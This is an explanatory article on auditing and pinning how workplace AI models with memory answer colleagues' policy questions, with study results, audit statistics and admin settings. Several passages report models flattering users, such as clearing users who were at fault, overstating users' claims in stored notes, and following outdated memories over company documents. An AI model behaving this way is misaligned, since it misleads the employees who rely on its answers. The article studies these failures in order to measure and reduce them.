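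Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 30% of users who were in the wrong when it had no context, and about 75% when it had a memory profile. As a rough estimate, if Ana and Ben are both partly to blame and the model's two answers are independent, memory raises the chance that it clears them both from 9% (0.30²) to about 56% (0.75²). Newer models may do much better.

An auditor who compares the wording of the two answers could easily miss this contradiction, because both say "No, it wasn't your fault". It appears only when the auditor replaces "your" with each person's name. Asking "Who was responsible for the delay?" from both accounts would avoid the problem.

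The dispute can also become more entrenched over time. In 39% of the runs by Mao and colleagues, the agent's note stated the user's claim with more authority than the user had. Ana's "I think Ben was late with the figures" might become "Ben delivers late" in the note, and influence what the model tells her about the next project.

Whether people believe such answers is a separate question. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. In a final task, those whose model used memories or survey answers about them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose model had no personal information. The group with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory. It may be more relevant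 here, because an answer like "it wasn't your fault" is usually plausible.

How Ana and Ben phrase the question matters too. In Meta's study, models with no user profile inappropriately agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. If Ben sounds certain and Ana asks what she might have missed, the model is more likely to correct Ana.

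## How to audit consistency inside an organization

Published studies used other people's profiles and questions, and often older models, so an employer can't tell from them how often its own staff get conflicting answers. It can find out with an audit in seven steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers the organization agrees on.
2. For each question, list the facts about the asker that may change the answer.
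3. Choose the profiles.
4. Ask every question several times with every profile.
5. Ask every question several times with no profile, as a no-memory baseline.
6. Score the answers and calculate the divergence for each question.
7. Trace each large divergence to its source by removing one layer of the prompt at a time.

### Choosing the questions

Two people who know the company's policies should each write down the correct answer to every question, including any details it must mention, such as the 12-week deadline for parental leave. If they disagree, the policy is unclear, and its owner must clarify it before anyone can fault the model. Requiring full agreement reduces the number of usable questions. Fang and colleagues kept the 422 questions that all three of their annotators accepted, but would have kept 1,061 if they had required only two to agree.

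A set of 40 questions could include 20 invariant ones, 10 role-dependent ones and 10 that the model can answer well only by using the profile, such as "Which template do I use for client reports?" Without those last 10, a system that ignored every memory could get the best score. For a similar reason, PersistBench includes cases where memory helps. Five of the invariant questions should cover policies that changed in the past year, since outdated memories do the most harm there.

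The auditor should settle the questions, answers and scoring rules before seeing any results, and try out the method on other questions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) audited AI models that choose remedies for consumer complaints. Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then tested his main hypotheses once on 1,000 new ones.

### Four designs

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
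|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | Whether a particular fact about a user changes answers | The personas may not resemble real profiles |
| Paired test accounts | Whether one feature of an account changes answers in the real product | Accounts take time to build and have thin histories |
| Replay of employees' profiles | How much answers differ between actual colleagues | The profiles are private and may be incomplete |
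| Past logs | What employees ask and what the system stores | Employees rarely ask identical questions, so there is no noise floor |

Invented personas are the cheapest option, and Banyas and colleagues used 100 of them. An employer can also use them to separate the effects of facts that usually go together. If most managers work at head office, a few invented managers in Lisbon would show whether an answer depends on the job or the location.

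Paired accounts come from research on search engines. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues created Google and Bing accounts that differed in one feature. To test gender, they used one male account, one "other" account and two identical female accounts. The difference between the female accounts' search results was the noise floor.

The researchers ran each search from the accounts at the same moment, using similar internet addresses and the ordinary web page instead of an API. They waited 11 minutes between searches because one Google search could affect another for about ten minutes.

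Hannák and colleagues also asked 300 people to run 80 searches from their own Google or Bing accounts, while two fresh accounts repeated each search. After subtracting the differences between the two fresh accounts, they attributed 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalization. But in the test accounts, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, even though the researchers also tried up to a month of artificial searching and clicking. They point out that this method can't prove personalization is absent, because researchers can test only the features they think of.

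Test accounts may also behave too simply. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls accounts that follow fixed rules "flat" and proposes having AI agents operate the accounts instead.

Waiting 11 minutes is not enough when an AI model has long-term memory, because it may save something from one test question and use it weeks later. Deleting the memories may not solve this either. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five AI products with invented users, and all five still revealed some personal details after deletion. An auditor should use fresh accounts for each batch of questions.

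The best example of replaying real data is OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the users had different names. They then checked whether the differences matched harmful stereotypes. In a random sample of chats, fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers differed in a way that matched a harmful gender stereotype. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a stereotype, for example by suggesting engineering projects to Mary and education projects to John. An employer would also keep the question fixed, but would swap whole profiles instead of names.

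Past logs can also show how many stored memories are wrong. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used a language model to compare 2,050 ChatGPT memories with the users' own messages and found little or no support for about 9%. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% may be accurate, because the language model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. An employer could count how many memories contain a company rule, how many of those rules are out of date, and how often employees ask about them. Together, these counts would show how often an outdated memory could affect an answer.

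### Collecting 12,000 answers

With 60 profiles, 40 questions and five repeats, the audit produces 12,000 answers, and the no-memory baseline adds 200. Collecting them by hand at one minute each would take more than 200 hours, so most auditors will build a copy of the product and question it through an API.

The copy may not behave like the original. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chat products can add moderation filters and hidden instructions that API users don't get. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy is unlikely to be faithful unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the vendor's system prompt (the standing instructions added to every conversation).

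Those instructions can directly affect personalization. Eloundou and colleagues published the text that ChatGPT put around custom instructions in 2024. The text described the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and instructed the model to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related. Without that text, a copy of the product might personalize more than the original.

Memory is harder to copy, and Eloundou and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly through the API. They found about twice the rate of harmful stereotypes when a name was in memory as when it was in custom instructions, so an auditor who pastes memories into the custom instructions could underestimate their effect. To check the copy, the auditor could set up six test accounts in the real product and ask each one ten of the questions, five times per question. If these 300 answers differ much from the copy's,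 the auditor should not rely on the copy.

The auditor should also shuffle the 12,000 requests. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the change will then affect all profiles about equally.

Every profile should get exactly the same wording. Priest had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, regions, education levels and social classes. For one of the systems he tested, the styles' consistent effect explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular phrasing, the order of the options and random variation. Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other models found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites they checked.

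Finally, the audit needs a test that should produce a difference. When Priest changed facts that mattered to a complaint, the systems responded 49–387 times as strongly as they did to style, so the small effect of style wasn't due to general insensitivity. For the leave question, the auditor could change Tom's start date from four months ago to two years ago. If the answer doesn't rise from 8 weeks to 20, the profile may not be reaching the model, and a divergence of zero wouldn't be evidence of consistency.

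### Why 12,000 answers are not 12,000 observations

Ana's five answers to a question all depend on the same profile, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Likewise, all 300 answers to a difficult question are more likely to be wrong. If the auditor wants to estimate the share of wrong answers, the variance of that estimate is approximately

V = σ²(users)/60 + σ²(questions)/40 + σ²(combinations)/2,400 + σ²(reruns)/12,000

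The third term covers effects specific to one user and one question, such as Ana's outdated memory about client dinners. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, so the total variance of a single answer is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If users account for 5% of that variance, questions for 20%, user-question combinations for 25% and reruns for 50%, V is about 0.00054 and the 95% margin of error is ±4.5 percentage points. Treating the answers as independent would give ±0.5 points. The 12,000 answers estimate the error rate about as precisely as 167 independent answers would.

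Doubling the repeats to ten would leave the margin at about 4.5 points, while doubling the questions to 80 would cut it to 3.4. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's margin by only 14%, and two or three were enough to estimate how much of the variation was random.

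The right margin also depends on whether the auditor wants to draw conclusions about new questions or only about the ones tested. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made the margin about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems, but twice the correct width for conclusions about the same 99 problems. If an employer cares only about its 40 questions, the second term disappears and the margin in the example falls to 1.8 points.

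The auditor can estimate the margin of error for divergence by resampling, since it has no such simple formula. The method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples the rows and columns of a table separately, which here means users and questions. A computer draws 60 users at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and then draws 40 questions in the same way. If it draws Ana twice and the dinner question three times, each of her five answers to that question counts six times. The computer then recalculates the divergence, skipping comparisons between copies of the same person because they would look like colleagues in close agreement. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

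Fang and colleagues resampled only the questions, but an employer that wants to generalize from 60 people to its whole staff has to resample people too. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), no exact bootstrap exists for data that vary by both person and question, but the resulting intervals are usually only slightly too wide.

### Scoring the answers

A judge can read each answer once and record its content, such as "20 weeks, deadline mentioned". Ordinary software can then compare the records. This spares the judge from comparing every pair of answers, which would take about 1.8 million comparisons.

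The prompt for an LLM judge should not reveal whose profile produced each answer. When Eloundou and colleagues identified the group that received each response, their judge labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. They then hid the groups and presented each pair of responses in both orders. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users. An auditor should therefore check the judge against human ratings separately for each type of comparison.

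People also need to grade a sample of answers to measure the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes these errors with two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the judge marks a share p of all answers correct, the corrected share is

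(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, with p = 0.90, q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80, the corrected share is 0.70 / 0.75, or 93%.

Suppose Ben's answers are also 93% correct, but he has asked for informal language, and the judge recognizes only 85% of correct answers in that style. It will mark 81% of his answers correct. If the auditor corrects this figure using the error rates for formal answers, the result is still 81%, and Ben's answers seem 12 points less accurate than his colleagues'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set of error rates across models without justification, and the same caution applies to profiles.

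### Reading the results

The results of such an audit might look like this. All the figures are invented. Divergence is in percentage points, and the other figures are in percent.

| Questions | Correct without profile | Correct with profile | Disagreement between users (B) | Disagreement within users (W) | Divergence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on unchanged policies | 96 | 95 | 8 | 7 | 1 (0–2) |
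| 5 on recently changed policies | 94 | 78 | 34 | 14 | 20 (8–33) |
| 10 role-dependent | 88 | 91 | 15 | 12 | 3 (0–7) |
| 10 that need the profile | 20 | 81 | – | – | – |

For role-dependent questions, B compares only people who match on the listed facts, and an answer given without a profile counts as correct if it covers every case or asks for the missing fact. The last row lists no divergence because those answers should differ.

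Across all 40 questions, accuracy rises from 75% without profiles to 88% with them, but this average hides the drop in the second row. The model usually knows the new policies, since it gets 94% right without a profile, but something in the profiles lowers that to 78%. The auditor should then look at individual users, because the 78% could come from 48 people who get the right answer 94% of the time and 12 who get it 15% of the time. Five questions are too few for a reliable interval, so the auditor should also report each one separately.

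The baseline is reliable only as an average across questions. Even if all five baseline answers to one question are correct, the true error rate on that question could be as high as 45%, so a suspicious question needs more baseline runs.

The report should also separate differences between groups from differences between individuals. In Priest's audit, complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or higher-status people were slightly more likely to win money, by at most half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. An employer that compared only managers with non-managers could similarly miss the 12 people with wrong answers.

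### Tracing a divergence to its source

The audit compares 1,770 pairs of users on each of 40 questions, so some large differences will be due to chance. Before looking for the cause of a large difference, the auditor should repeat the question for both users and check that the model and reasoning level were the same.

Suppose Ana keeps getting "$100" as the limit for client dinners, although it is now $60. The auditor removes one layer at a time and asks 20 times with each version:

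| Version of Ana's prompt | Runs that answer "$100" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 17 |
| No custom instructions | 16 |
| No saved memories | 3 |
| No details from past chats | 15 |
| No company documents | 20 |
| No profile | 1 |

The saved memories are the main cause of the error. Removing the company documents makes the answer worse, which suggests that the search finds the new policy but the model usually follows the memory instead. The auditor can then remove individual memories until the error disappears.

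This method fails when two layers contain the same mistake. If the old limit were also in the details from past chats, removing either layer alone might change nothing. So the auditor should also start with an empty profile and add one layer at a time.

Differences in document access need a separate test. The auditor can give two test accounts empty profiles and set one to Ana's permissions and the other to Ben's. If the two accounts' answers still differ, the documents are the likely cause.

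### Protecting employees' privacy

An employer that collects its staff's AI memories will learn things it should not know. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that 28% of the memories studied contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants.

Consent is also harder to give freely at work, because an employee may worry about how a refusal will look. An outside team can recruit the volunteers and keep their names from the employer. Volunteers should be able to read their profiles and remove anything before handing them over.

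But the list of memories that a volunteer sees may be incomplete, so a replay based on it may underestimate how much answers differ. Jarin and colleagues found that direct questions revealed, on average, about 20 percentage points more of their invented users' details than the products' memory pages displayed. Auditors should look for hidden memories only in test accounts, because an employee can't meaningfully consent to sharing details she doesn't know the system has.

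To limit what people saw, Eloundou and colleagues used software to remove identifying details from private chats and a language model to read them. Human raters saw only conversations from public datasets. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* covered 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also removed names and other identifiers on arrival, then analyzed the text with an open-weight model they ran offline, so no outside AI company received it. An employer could likewise remove identifiers and run the judging model offline, and have people check that model's judgments on invented profiles.

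Removing details can spoil the audit, though. If the software replaces "Lisbon" with a generic label, the model can no longer work out how much parental leave Marta gets. The auditor should keep the facts listed for each question and remove the rest where possible, though this makes the profile less realistic. Even without a name, a part-time analyst in Lisbon may be easy to identify, so managers should see results only for groups of, say, ten or more. If the audit finds that Marta has been getting the wrong leave figure, the outside team should tell her directly.

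### Longer conversations and repeat audits

Employees often ask follow-up questions, but an auditor can't simply replay a whole conversation because, as Eloundou and colleagues note, the user might have written something different next if the model's first answer had been different. The auditor can instead send a fixed second message that makes sense after any answer, such as "My manager told me it was 16 weeks. Are you sure?", and record whether the model sticks to a correct answer. Each conversation should count as one observation, however many messages it contains.

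Audit results also go out of date. Hannák and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for long because search engines kept changing, and AI products change quickly too. An employer should repeat the full audit when the vendor changes the model or its memory features, or when an administrator rewrites the organization instructions. After a policy change, the employer only needs to update the answers and repeat the questions that the change affects, including with some profiles that still contain the old rule.

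Vendors may change hidden instructions without announcing it, and a small weekly test can help detect such changes. Asking ten questions five times with each of two fixed profiles produces only 100 answers. If the answers change suddenly while the company's own settings and documents have stayed the same, the vendor has probably changed something, which is a reason to repeat the full audit.

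## Ways to pin behavior and what they cost

If an audit traces Ana's wrong dinner limit to her saved memories, the organization can delete the sentence that caused it or change what the model receives for everyone. Pinning means making some part of a model's behavior, inputs or answers the same for every user. An organization can pin the model, the organization instructions, some or all of the profile, the retrieved documents, or the answer itself. It can't pin the question, because employees will phrase it in their own words.

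| What the organization pins | Divergence this removes | Divergence this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Differences between models and reasoning levels | Effects of profiles and documents |
| Organization instructions | Effects of the profile that the instructions tell the model to ignore, if it obeys | Anything the instructions don't cover |
| Memory off for everyone | Effects of saved memories and chat history | Effects of documents and, in some products, custom instructions |
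| Which memories are eligible | Effects of the excluded memories | Effects of the memories that still qualify |
| Source documents | Conflicts between versions and between people's permissions | Memories that contradict the documents |
| Approved answers | All divergence on the questions the system recognizes | Divergence on other questions and on follow-ups |

Colleagues already share organization instructions. Unlike the other methods, these instructions therefore reduce divergence only when they specify how the model should treat something that differs between colleagues, such as memories.

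### The model and its settings

An administrator of ChatGPT Enterprise can set a default model for new chats, but members can still switch to any other model they have access to. Pinning the model therefore requires removing access to the others.

Roles make this harder. Permissions from different roles add up, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. If Ben's sales role turns a model off, but he also belongs to a pilot group whose role turns it on, he keeps the model. If any role that sets Ben's default model uses the "User's last choice" setting, his new chats open with whatever model he used most recently. Administrators can check for access conflicts on a test page that shows which models a member can use and which settings are responsible.

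Reaching a usage limit can also change which model a person gets. In April 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant Mini the fallback for people who had reached their limit on GPT-5.3 Instant, and it did not appear in the list of models. After a morning of heavy use, Ana could have been using a smaller model than Ben without choosing it.

Even a perfect pin lasts only as long as the vendor keeps offering the model. An employer has no copy of a proprietary model's weights, so when the vendor retires a version, everyone has to switch to another. In October 2026, six months after that entry about GPT-5.3, OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to Enterprise chats. The rollout used an existing access setting and gave administrators no new preview period. OpenAI says that under "User's last choice", an older saved model can also move up to the current recommended generation. Each model change can alter how well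 the organization's instructions work, so the employer has to test them again.

An organization can keep an open-weight model on its own servers indefinitely, but it then has to run the servers and forgo later improvements, which can be large. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-6-Sol relied on users' mistaken claims far less often than GPT-5.5 did. An employer that had pinned GPT-5.5 would have missed that improvement.

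### Organization instructions

When an organization's instructions to Claude conflict with a user's own, the organization's take precedence. In Anthropic's example, the organization asks for formal English and a user asks for a casual tone, so Claude replies formally. But this order of precedence is only an instruction in the prompt, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may vary in rare cases where the two sets of instructions directly contradict each other.

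An organization can avoid some contradictions by making its instructions specific. Ben's custom instructions ask for short answers. If the organization asks for "thorough" ones, the model has to choose between the two, but a short answer can still follow an instruction to "always mention deadlines." For Ana's problem with the dinner limit, the instruction might be "Never take company rules from memory. Use only the policy documents."

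Only owners can see organization instructions, so Ben can't tell whether one has overridden his preference. Changes can take up to an hour to take effect, so an auditor should allow for the delay. The instructions also can't disable Claude's safety rules, so they can't make the model answer a question it must refuse under those rules.

*Who's Asking?* gives direct evidence that a shared instruction can reduce the effect of a profile. Before their main experiment, Akpinar and colleagues tested a short system prompt that called the model "an objective question-answering assistant" and asked for accurate, clear and concise answers. They measured how much a persona changed accuracy, as a percentage of accuracy without one.

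| Model, question set and persona | Change without the prompt | Change with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SimpleQA, unrelated | 89.16% | 57.93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA, unrelated | 22.14% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA, matching | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TabFact, matching | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The prompt removed nearly all of the persona's effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA, but about a third of it for the older Claude 3 Sonnet. It did little harm to accuracy in other conditions.

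The 0.3% is a best case, though. Akpinar and colleagues kept the prompt in all their later experiments and still found losses, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with skeptical and credulous users. An instruction to be objective can stop a model from reacting to one kind of user but not another, so an organization has to test its own instructions with several kinds of profile. The researchers compared results with and without the prompt only for Claude models, all now old.

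### Turning memory off

Administrators control memory by role in ChatGPT Enterprise. The default role and each custom role have two settings, "Use shared memory" and, nested under it, "Use improved memory".

"Shared memory" is probably the main switch for ordinary memory, not a pool of colleagues' memories. The name may refer to one user's separate chats sharing the same memory. OpenAI doesn't define the term on the settings page or use it in its general guide to memory. OpenAI's descriptions of Enterprise memory don't mention a common store, and it rules out sharing memories in ChatGPT Business, a different plan. An administrator can check with two test accounts, by asking the first to remember an invented project name and then asking the second what the project is called.

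"Improved memory" is OpenAI's newer system, which draws on past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that the system would be on by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces after about two weeks of early access, unless an administrator opted out. Users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. So if an administrator leaves the settings alone, Ana may have the new system while Ben has the old one.

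Microsoft 365 Copilot has a broader switch, Enhanced personalization, which an administrator can turn off for particular users or the whole organization. Copilot then stops using saved memories, chat history and custom instructions, and users can't turn them back on. This removes nearly all of the profile, so what still differs between colleagues is mostly the documents they can open.

The products also differ in what happens to existing memories. According to Microsoft, when an administrator turns personalization off, Copilot keeps saved memories and custom instructions but deletes details from chat history after 30 days. If the administrator turns personalization back on a year later, Ana's sentence about the $100 limit will presumably still be there. An employer can therefore try a month without memory fairly safely in Copilot, but not in ChatGPT Business, where turning memory off for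 the workspace deletes the members' saved memories.

Administrators of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can keep memory off by never making it available.

Turning memory off doesn't remove sycophancy, because models also flatter users when they have no information about them. It also removes the memories that help. Marta would have to explain again which template her team uses, and the model would lose Tom's start date, which it needs to work out his leave, unless it can find the date in a document.

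### Letting in only some memories

A more selective approach would keep Marta's template and exclude Ana's dinner limit. Copilot administrators can't do this in advance because, according to Microsoft, they can't restrict what type of information enters memory. Microsoft also says that memory actions aren't recorded in the audit log.

However, Copilot administrators can search users' memories with the company's legal search tools and delete them. After the dinner limit changed, an administrator could have searched for "$100" and removed the outdated sentences. Those tools can't yet find custom instructions, and the search would let administrators read private memories.

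Another option is to keep all the memories in the prompt and instruct the model on how to use them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on PersistBench with five models and 50 cases for each of three kinds of memory: irrelevant ones, ones that can encourage sycophancy, and helpful ones. In a restrictive prompt, they told the model to ignore all memories by default and use one only when a correct answer strictly required it. They also tested a permissive prompt that asked for every response to be personalized.

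A program called GEPA produced a third prompt. It gave a model examples of good and bad answers with a judge's reasons, had the model rewrite the instructions, and repeated this to reduce all three kinds of failure. The resulting prompt instructed the answering model to sort memories into those directly relevant to the question, those useful only for tone, and those to ignore. It also instructed the model not to treat a user's beliefs as facts or praise the user excessively.

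The restrictive prompt reduced leakage and sycophancy but also suppressed helpful memories. The optimized prompt gave a better balance. No other prompt used helpful memories better while also producing less sycophancy or less leakage. But most of the benefit was in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. GEPA optimized the prompt using 20 examples of each kind from the same benchmark as the test cases, so the prompt might do less well on an employer's own questions.

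The general wording of the system prompt made little difference. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 58% whether the researchers used their ChatGPT-style prompt or ones in the style of Claude's and Gemini's. An organization that wants to limit the effect of memory therefore has to write instructions about memory.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a fourth prompt from the judges' scoring rules. One of its instructions was to leave out the user's own preferences when a question concerns someone else, such as a team or a client. This would suit many workplaces, and it should keep Ben's preference for refundable fares out of his team's travel guidelines. But the optimized prompt did better against sycophancy overall.

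Instructions rely on the model to ignore text it has already received. A filter removes memories before they reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two kinds. The first kept only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's to pass a threshold. The second used a small language model to choose the relevant memories. The table shows average failure rates in percent.

| Memories the model received | Leaked an irrelevant memory | Gave a sycophantic answer | Failed to make full use of helpful memories |
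|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 88 | 20 |
| Only those with similarity above 0.6 | 0 | 14 | 97 |
| Only those a language model chose | 31 | Almost unchanged | 27 |

The strict threshold nearly eliminated the failures that memory causes, but the model almost never made full use of helpful memories. The threshold must therefore have excluded almost every memory, which has nearly the same effect as turning memory off. Similarity is a crude test of whether a memory is useful. Marta's question "How should I lay out the report for Friday?" may have little in common with the stored sentence "Uses the blue template for Banco Azul", even though that sentence is exactly what she needs.

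The language model was better at judging relevance. It reduced leakage by more than a third and only slightly impaired the use of helpful memories. But it barely reduced sycophancy, probably because the memories that cause it, such as Ben's pride in his product launch, are often relevant to the question. A filter would have to separate facts from opinions, or exclude any memory that contains a company rule. Pulipaka and colleagues recommend not storing inappropriate memories in the first place, but they did not test a system that does this.

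### Learning when memory helps

Developers could instead train a model to recognize when a memory improves an answer. As a first step, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) trains a predictor of whether a person will prefer an answer written with memory or one written without. The paper doesn't train an assistant, but developers might later use the predictor's output as a reward for training one.

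The researchers recruited 87 people, who built memory profiles from their ChatGPT histories and recent life events. For each of a person's past questions, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one with none, and the person chose between them. The instructions for using memory varied, and the table gives the results in percent.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
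|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Memory gave no clear advantage even with the most cautious instruction, and pushing the model to personalize made its answers less popular. The results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answer with memory more often for Claude and GPT, but for Gemini they preferred the answer without it by 59.5% to 30.7%.

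These percentages don't show how often memory helps in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 recent questions where memory changed the answer most. For many of the other 85, the answers with and without memory may have been similar.

To build the predictor, a language model read examples of people's choices and proposed reasons for them, which the researchers had it merge into 12 features in one experiment. Each feature x compares the two answers, for instance by their length or by how far they make unwarranted assumptions about the user. The predicted probability that the person prefers the answer with memory is

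p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

The predictor learned the constant b and the weights w from people's choices. It was right in 72.8% of cases, all from people whose choices it had not learned from. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right in 55.0%, and GPT-5.2 acting as a judge was right in 58.1%.

The test covered only the 291 cases in which people had a strong preference. Even in those cases, a perfect score is probably impossible, because people are not fully consistent in their choices. When ten of them made some of the choices again three days later, they chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where their first preference had been strong.

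Much of what the predictor learned has nothing to do with memory. The number of headings had the largest weight, 0.646, which means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a preference for the answer with memory by e^0.646, or 1.9. Length had the next largest weight, followed by the relevance of the memories, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. With only the features related to memory, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

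The study's most useful warning for developers is that automatic judges choose answers with memory more often than people do. People chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of cases, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% and Skywork, a standard reward model, in 81.1%. Using such judges as a reward would train a model to use memory more than people want.

Better predictions of preference would still not be enough for company facts. If Ana wants to spend $100 on dinner, she may well prefer the answer that lets her, whether or not it is correct. The predictor also needs two finished answers to compare, so a live product would have to write every answer twice. Retraining a model against unwanted effects of a profile, as Fang and colleagues did with DRIFTLENS, avoids the second answer, but an employer needs access to the model's weights.

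### Pinning the documents

If the old and new dinner limits are both on the company's servers, deleting memories won't prevent every conflict. The company can keep one current version of each policy, label it with the date it took effect, and give all staff access to it.

Some products can also let a group draw on the same documents. In ChatGPT Enterprise, a team can set up recurring tasks that use one connected account, which determines what the tasks can read. Everyone on the team then gets a result from the same sources, but whoever connects the account must make sure that every member is allowed to see everything it can open. For ordinary questions, colleagues can use a shared ChatGPT project with its own sources, instructions and memory.

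Many organizations did something similar with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces from December 11, 2026, or from February 11, 2027 for workspaces with an approved extension, and to move users to plugins. An organization that pinned its policy assistant this way now has to rebuild and retest it.

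A model may still follow a memory that contradicts a pinned document, as some did in MemSyco-Bench, so the organization should also tell it which source to follow.

### What stays random, and approved answers

If the company pins the model, the instructions, the profile and the documents, Ana and Ben send identical prompts. The divergence falls to zero, but the noise floor remains because the software still draws each answer at random.

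PersistBench shows how much a model's answers to one fixed prompt can vary. GPT-5.2 gave a sycophantic answer in 36% of cases on a single attempt, and at least once in three attempts in 59% of cases. So in at least 23% of cases, the judge rated one answer acceptable and another sycophantic, even though the memories and the question were the same.

Administrators can do little about this. OpenAI's workspace settings cover the model, the reasoning level and, for some uses, speed, but list no temperature control. Rounding can make answers differ even at a temperature of zero.

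Approved answers avoid the problem by leaving the model out. The HR department writes each answer once, and the software returns it word for word when it recognizes an employee's question. The text has to be right for everyone who might ask, so the answer to a role-dependent question must cover each case: "Head office: 20 weeks after 12 months of service, 8 before. Lisbon: 24 and 10. Apply at least 12 weeks before your leave starts." Ana, Marta and Tom can each find their own figure, and nobody's profile can change the answer.

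The software still has to recognize the question, so setting a threshold is again difficult. If the match is too strict, "How long can I stay home with the baby?" goes to the model, and if it is too loose, someone who asks about sick leave gets the text on parental leave. Follow-up questions usually go to the model as well. If the product gives the approved text to the model as a source instead of displaying it, the model may shorten it for Ben and drop the deadline.

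Someone also has to update each approved answer when the policy changes, so the method suits a few dozen common or high-stakes questions better than a whole handbook. For the rest, the organization could adopt Anthropic's sample instruction to refer HR policy questions to the HR department. If the model follows it, colleagues would get the same reply, but they would have to wait for a person to tell them how much leave they get.

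## Whether an organization should pin behavior

Most ways of pinning behavior take something useful away from employees, such as a preferred model or the memory of which template Marta uses. An organization therefore has to decide whether more consistent answers are worth that loss, and for which questions.

### The case for pinning

The case for pinning behavior rests on four claims: staff rely on the model's answers, similar cases should get similar answers, the organization is accountable for those answers, and nobody can check unpinned answers in advance.

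Staff rely on some answers more than others. Tom may plan a year around the leave figure the model gives him, and he is unlikely to check it in the handbook, because he asked the model so that he wouldn't have to. If he asks for a draft email, he will at least read it before sending it. Reliance may also grow with use. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that people became slightly more willing to follow the model's advice with each session, whether or not the model had personal information about them.

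The like-cases principle supports giving Ana and Ben the same leave figure but counts against giving it to Marta. An organization could therefore make its role-dependent answers less fair by removing every fact about the asker from the prompt.

Accountability is a good reason to control answers about the organization's own rules, especially since courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for what their chatbots told the public. It is a weaker reason to control how Ben outlines a presentation, which is his own responsibility. Pinning also makes the organization responsible for more. If HR approves a text with the wrong deadline, the error can't be attributed to an employee's profile.

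Pinning behavior makes a model's answers easier to check. A company with 1,000 employees and 40 common policy questions has 40,000 combinations of profile and question, and the profiles keep changing. Without profiles, it has 40 questions, plus some variation in which documents people can open. But employees will phrase each question in many ways, and the model still draws its answers at random, so only approved text can be checked completely. For everything else, pinning lets the company learn more about other accounts from a test on one.

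These claims justify pinning the substance of answers that people act on without checking and that the organization is responsible for, but they provide little reason to pin anything else.

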